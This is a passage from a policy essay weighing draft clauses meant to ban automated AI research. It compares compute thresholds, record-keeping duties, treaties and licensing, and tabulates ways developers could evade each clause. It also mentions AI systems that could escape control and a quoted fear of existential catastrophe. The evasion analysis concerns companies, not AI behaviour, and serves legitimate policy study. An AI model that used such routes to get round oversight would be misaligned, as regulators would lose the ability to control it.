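The threshold does not measure software progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a scenario in which automated researchers improve architectures, training methods, data and the software around models. Progress could be especially fast because none of this requires building more chips. A threshold on training would not stop much of the research involved. Karpathy's 700 experiments used about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, one fifty-thousandth of the 10²⁵ threshold. A laboratory could also add automated researchers without a new training run. Future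 of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* estimates that training a model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running it, so a company that has finished training could use the same chips to run many copies.

A drafter could lower the threshold as methods improve. If the computing needed for the same performance falls by a factor G each year, then after *n* years the threshold should be:

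threshold = 10²⁵ / Gⁿ

At twofold progress a year, the right threshold after three years is about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, but at tenfold progress it is 10²². Published estimates of G vary by more than that. The secretary would set the limit using the same measurements that make clause O hard to apply, although an administrative rule does not have to satisfy a jury. No adjustment to the limit would account for better tools, which can raise a model's performance without any training.

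Developers would evade the limit by training models just below it, or by doing research on small models and waiting for permission to train a large one. The clause catches additional harmless work, mainly the training of large models for narrow tasks such as weather forecasting or translation. Developers of these models would need permission even if the models could not write code.

### A duty to keep records

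*Any person who uses AI systems in AI research above a stated amount of computing must log the work, test for capability gains at fixed intervals and report the results to the agency.*

This clause makes poor record-keeping an offence but doesn't ban any research. It stops a laboratory from escaping clause O by never measuring its gains. The regulator has to prove only that the laboratory did the research and failed to keep or submit the required records. Khanna's plan to punish staff who disable logging has a similar effect.

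American banks have long had a comparable duty to report cash transactions above $10,000. Customers responded by splitting large sums into smaller ones, and Congress made this a crime in 1986. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler had bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 at several banks. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the government had not proved that he knew the splitting itself was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year. AI companies could divide a project among subsidiaries to keep each below the limit, so the statute would have to add up the work of related companies and specify what their managers must know for the splitting to be an offence.

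Records can also incriminate the people who keep them. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court overturned a gambler's conviction for failing to register and pay a tax on betting, because registration would have been an admission of crime in most states. The European Court of Human Rights' *Presumption of innocence* (2025) also treats the privilege against self-incrimination as part of a fair trial. The record-keeping duty would be safer from such challenges if it applied to everyone who uses AI agents for AI research above the limit, most of whom would be acting lawfully. In the United States, companies cannot claim the privilege.

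The penalty for missing records must be high, because a guilty laboratory would choose a modest fine over keeping records that would prove an offence with a 20-year sentence. Record-keeping burdens innocent laboratories less than the other clauses do, since they lose time and some secrecy but can continue their research. But a complete log can stop prohibited work only if somebody reads it soon enough to intervene.

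None of the six versions defeats all the evasions that work against clauses P, O and C. The table shows how three of them would fare.

| Sample clause | Relabelling the work as safety research | Not measuring the gain | Dividing the work among companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose or effect | Fails if the gain is measurable | Fails if instructions reveal the aim | May work if no company knows the whole plan and the gain is hard to trace |
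| Licence for use | Fails, unless safety research is exempt | Makes no difference | Works while each company's system stays below the stated level |
| Rebuttable presumption | Works only with supporting evidence | Makes no difference | Works if no company meets all the specified conditions |
| Updated list | Fails if the list describes methods, not aims | Makes no difference | Fails if each part is on the list |
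| Computing threshold | Makes no difference | Unnecessary, because small-scale research is legal anyway | Works if no model exceeds the threshold |
| Duty to keep records | Logs may expose it | Is itself an offence | Works if unrelated companies each stay below the limit |

### Treaties, criminal statutes and licences

A treaty has to rely on facts that a foreign inspector can observe, which favours a computing threshold, despite its gaps, together with a presumption. Human-rights law protects individuals from unfair presumptions but does not protect governments accused of breaking a treaty, so a treaty can reverse the burden of proof more freely. The accused state would still need a practical way to clear itself. If it could do so only by showing its training code to a rival, it might prefer to remain under suspicion. An updated list also suits a treaty if members can agree on changes quickly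 and trust the experts who propose them.

A criminal statute has to give fair warning, and prosecutors have to prove violations to a high standard. Its drafter could write a narrow ban on unlicensed AI research that applies only to people who know what their system can do and what it is doing, and also make it an offence not to keep records. A missing licence or log is much easier to prove than a secret aim. Presumptions and frequently changing lists are riskier in a criminal statute because a mistake could send somebody to prison.

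A licensing scheme can tolerate more uncertainty, because the applicant has to supply the evidence and the agency can ask for more. Capability thresholds therefore work better there than in criminal law. The agency can also change the conditions as agents improve. The main risks are that the agency becomes too slow, or too close to the companies it supervises. The Standard reports that US Executive Order 14409 currently rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, though Congress could overrule it by statute.

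The three kinds of law can support one another even if their definitions differ. A treaty might presume that an unlicensed project above a certain size aims at forbidden research, but an American court could not instruct jurors to presume the same. Congress could instead make it a crime to run a project of that size without a licence, which would satisfy the treaty without requiring anyone to prove or presume a purpose.

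### Objections to any ban

Some critics think that better drafting would not solve the main problem. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the Sanders and Casar bill would punish people for what AI systems could do rather than for actual harm, and argues that it would outlaw systems already in use. The sponsors themselves say in their press release that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which is very close to the first precursor characteristic. The objection is strong against a capability-based ban without a numerical level. A ban that applies only to unlicensed research would answer much of it, because ordinary customers could keep their models.

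Supporters of a ban do not agree on whether the forbidden technology exists. Khanna describes it as AI that can train itself without people and says that "we don't have the capability to do [it] right now", according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. A ban based on that definition would barely affect current users and would prevent companies from reaching a dangerous stage. But Khanna also supports the Sanders and Casar bill, whose definition could take away tools that researchers use every day. A drafter cannot promise both immediate protection from automated research and no disruption to existing products.

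Every version except perhaps the duty to keep records would hinder useful research. A cautious legal department might cancel projects like AlphaEvolve's mathematical runs or Anthropic's alignment research, even if they were lawful, because the laboratory could not be sure of convincing a regulator. Exemptions for small projects and fast approval for safety research would reduce the damage, but each exemption would give developers another way to evade the prohibition by mislabelling their work.

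Supporters reply that the alternative could be much worse. The Los Angeles Times quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, as saying that the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity" on the current path. People who share this view will accept a broad definition even if it delays a good deal of valuable work, while those who think the risk is remote will find even a narrow ban too restrictive. Much of the disagreement about over-inclusion is therefore about how great the danger is, which rewording the definition cannot resolve.

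Critics also warn that restrictions would make the United States less competitive, especially if China kept developing AI. Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated nuclear treaties with the Soviet Union, and that the United States and China could do the same for AI. Khanna argues that China has its own reasons to agree, because a closed society has even more to fear from systems that escape control. He wants a treaty that is "both enforceable and verifiable", with monitoring of the leading laboratories. These are reasons China might sign, but inspectors would find limits on software research the hardest part of such a treaty to verify. Until they can, a ban would require the United States either to trust that Chinese laboratories are observing the same limits or to decide that slowing American research is worthwhile even if they are not.
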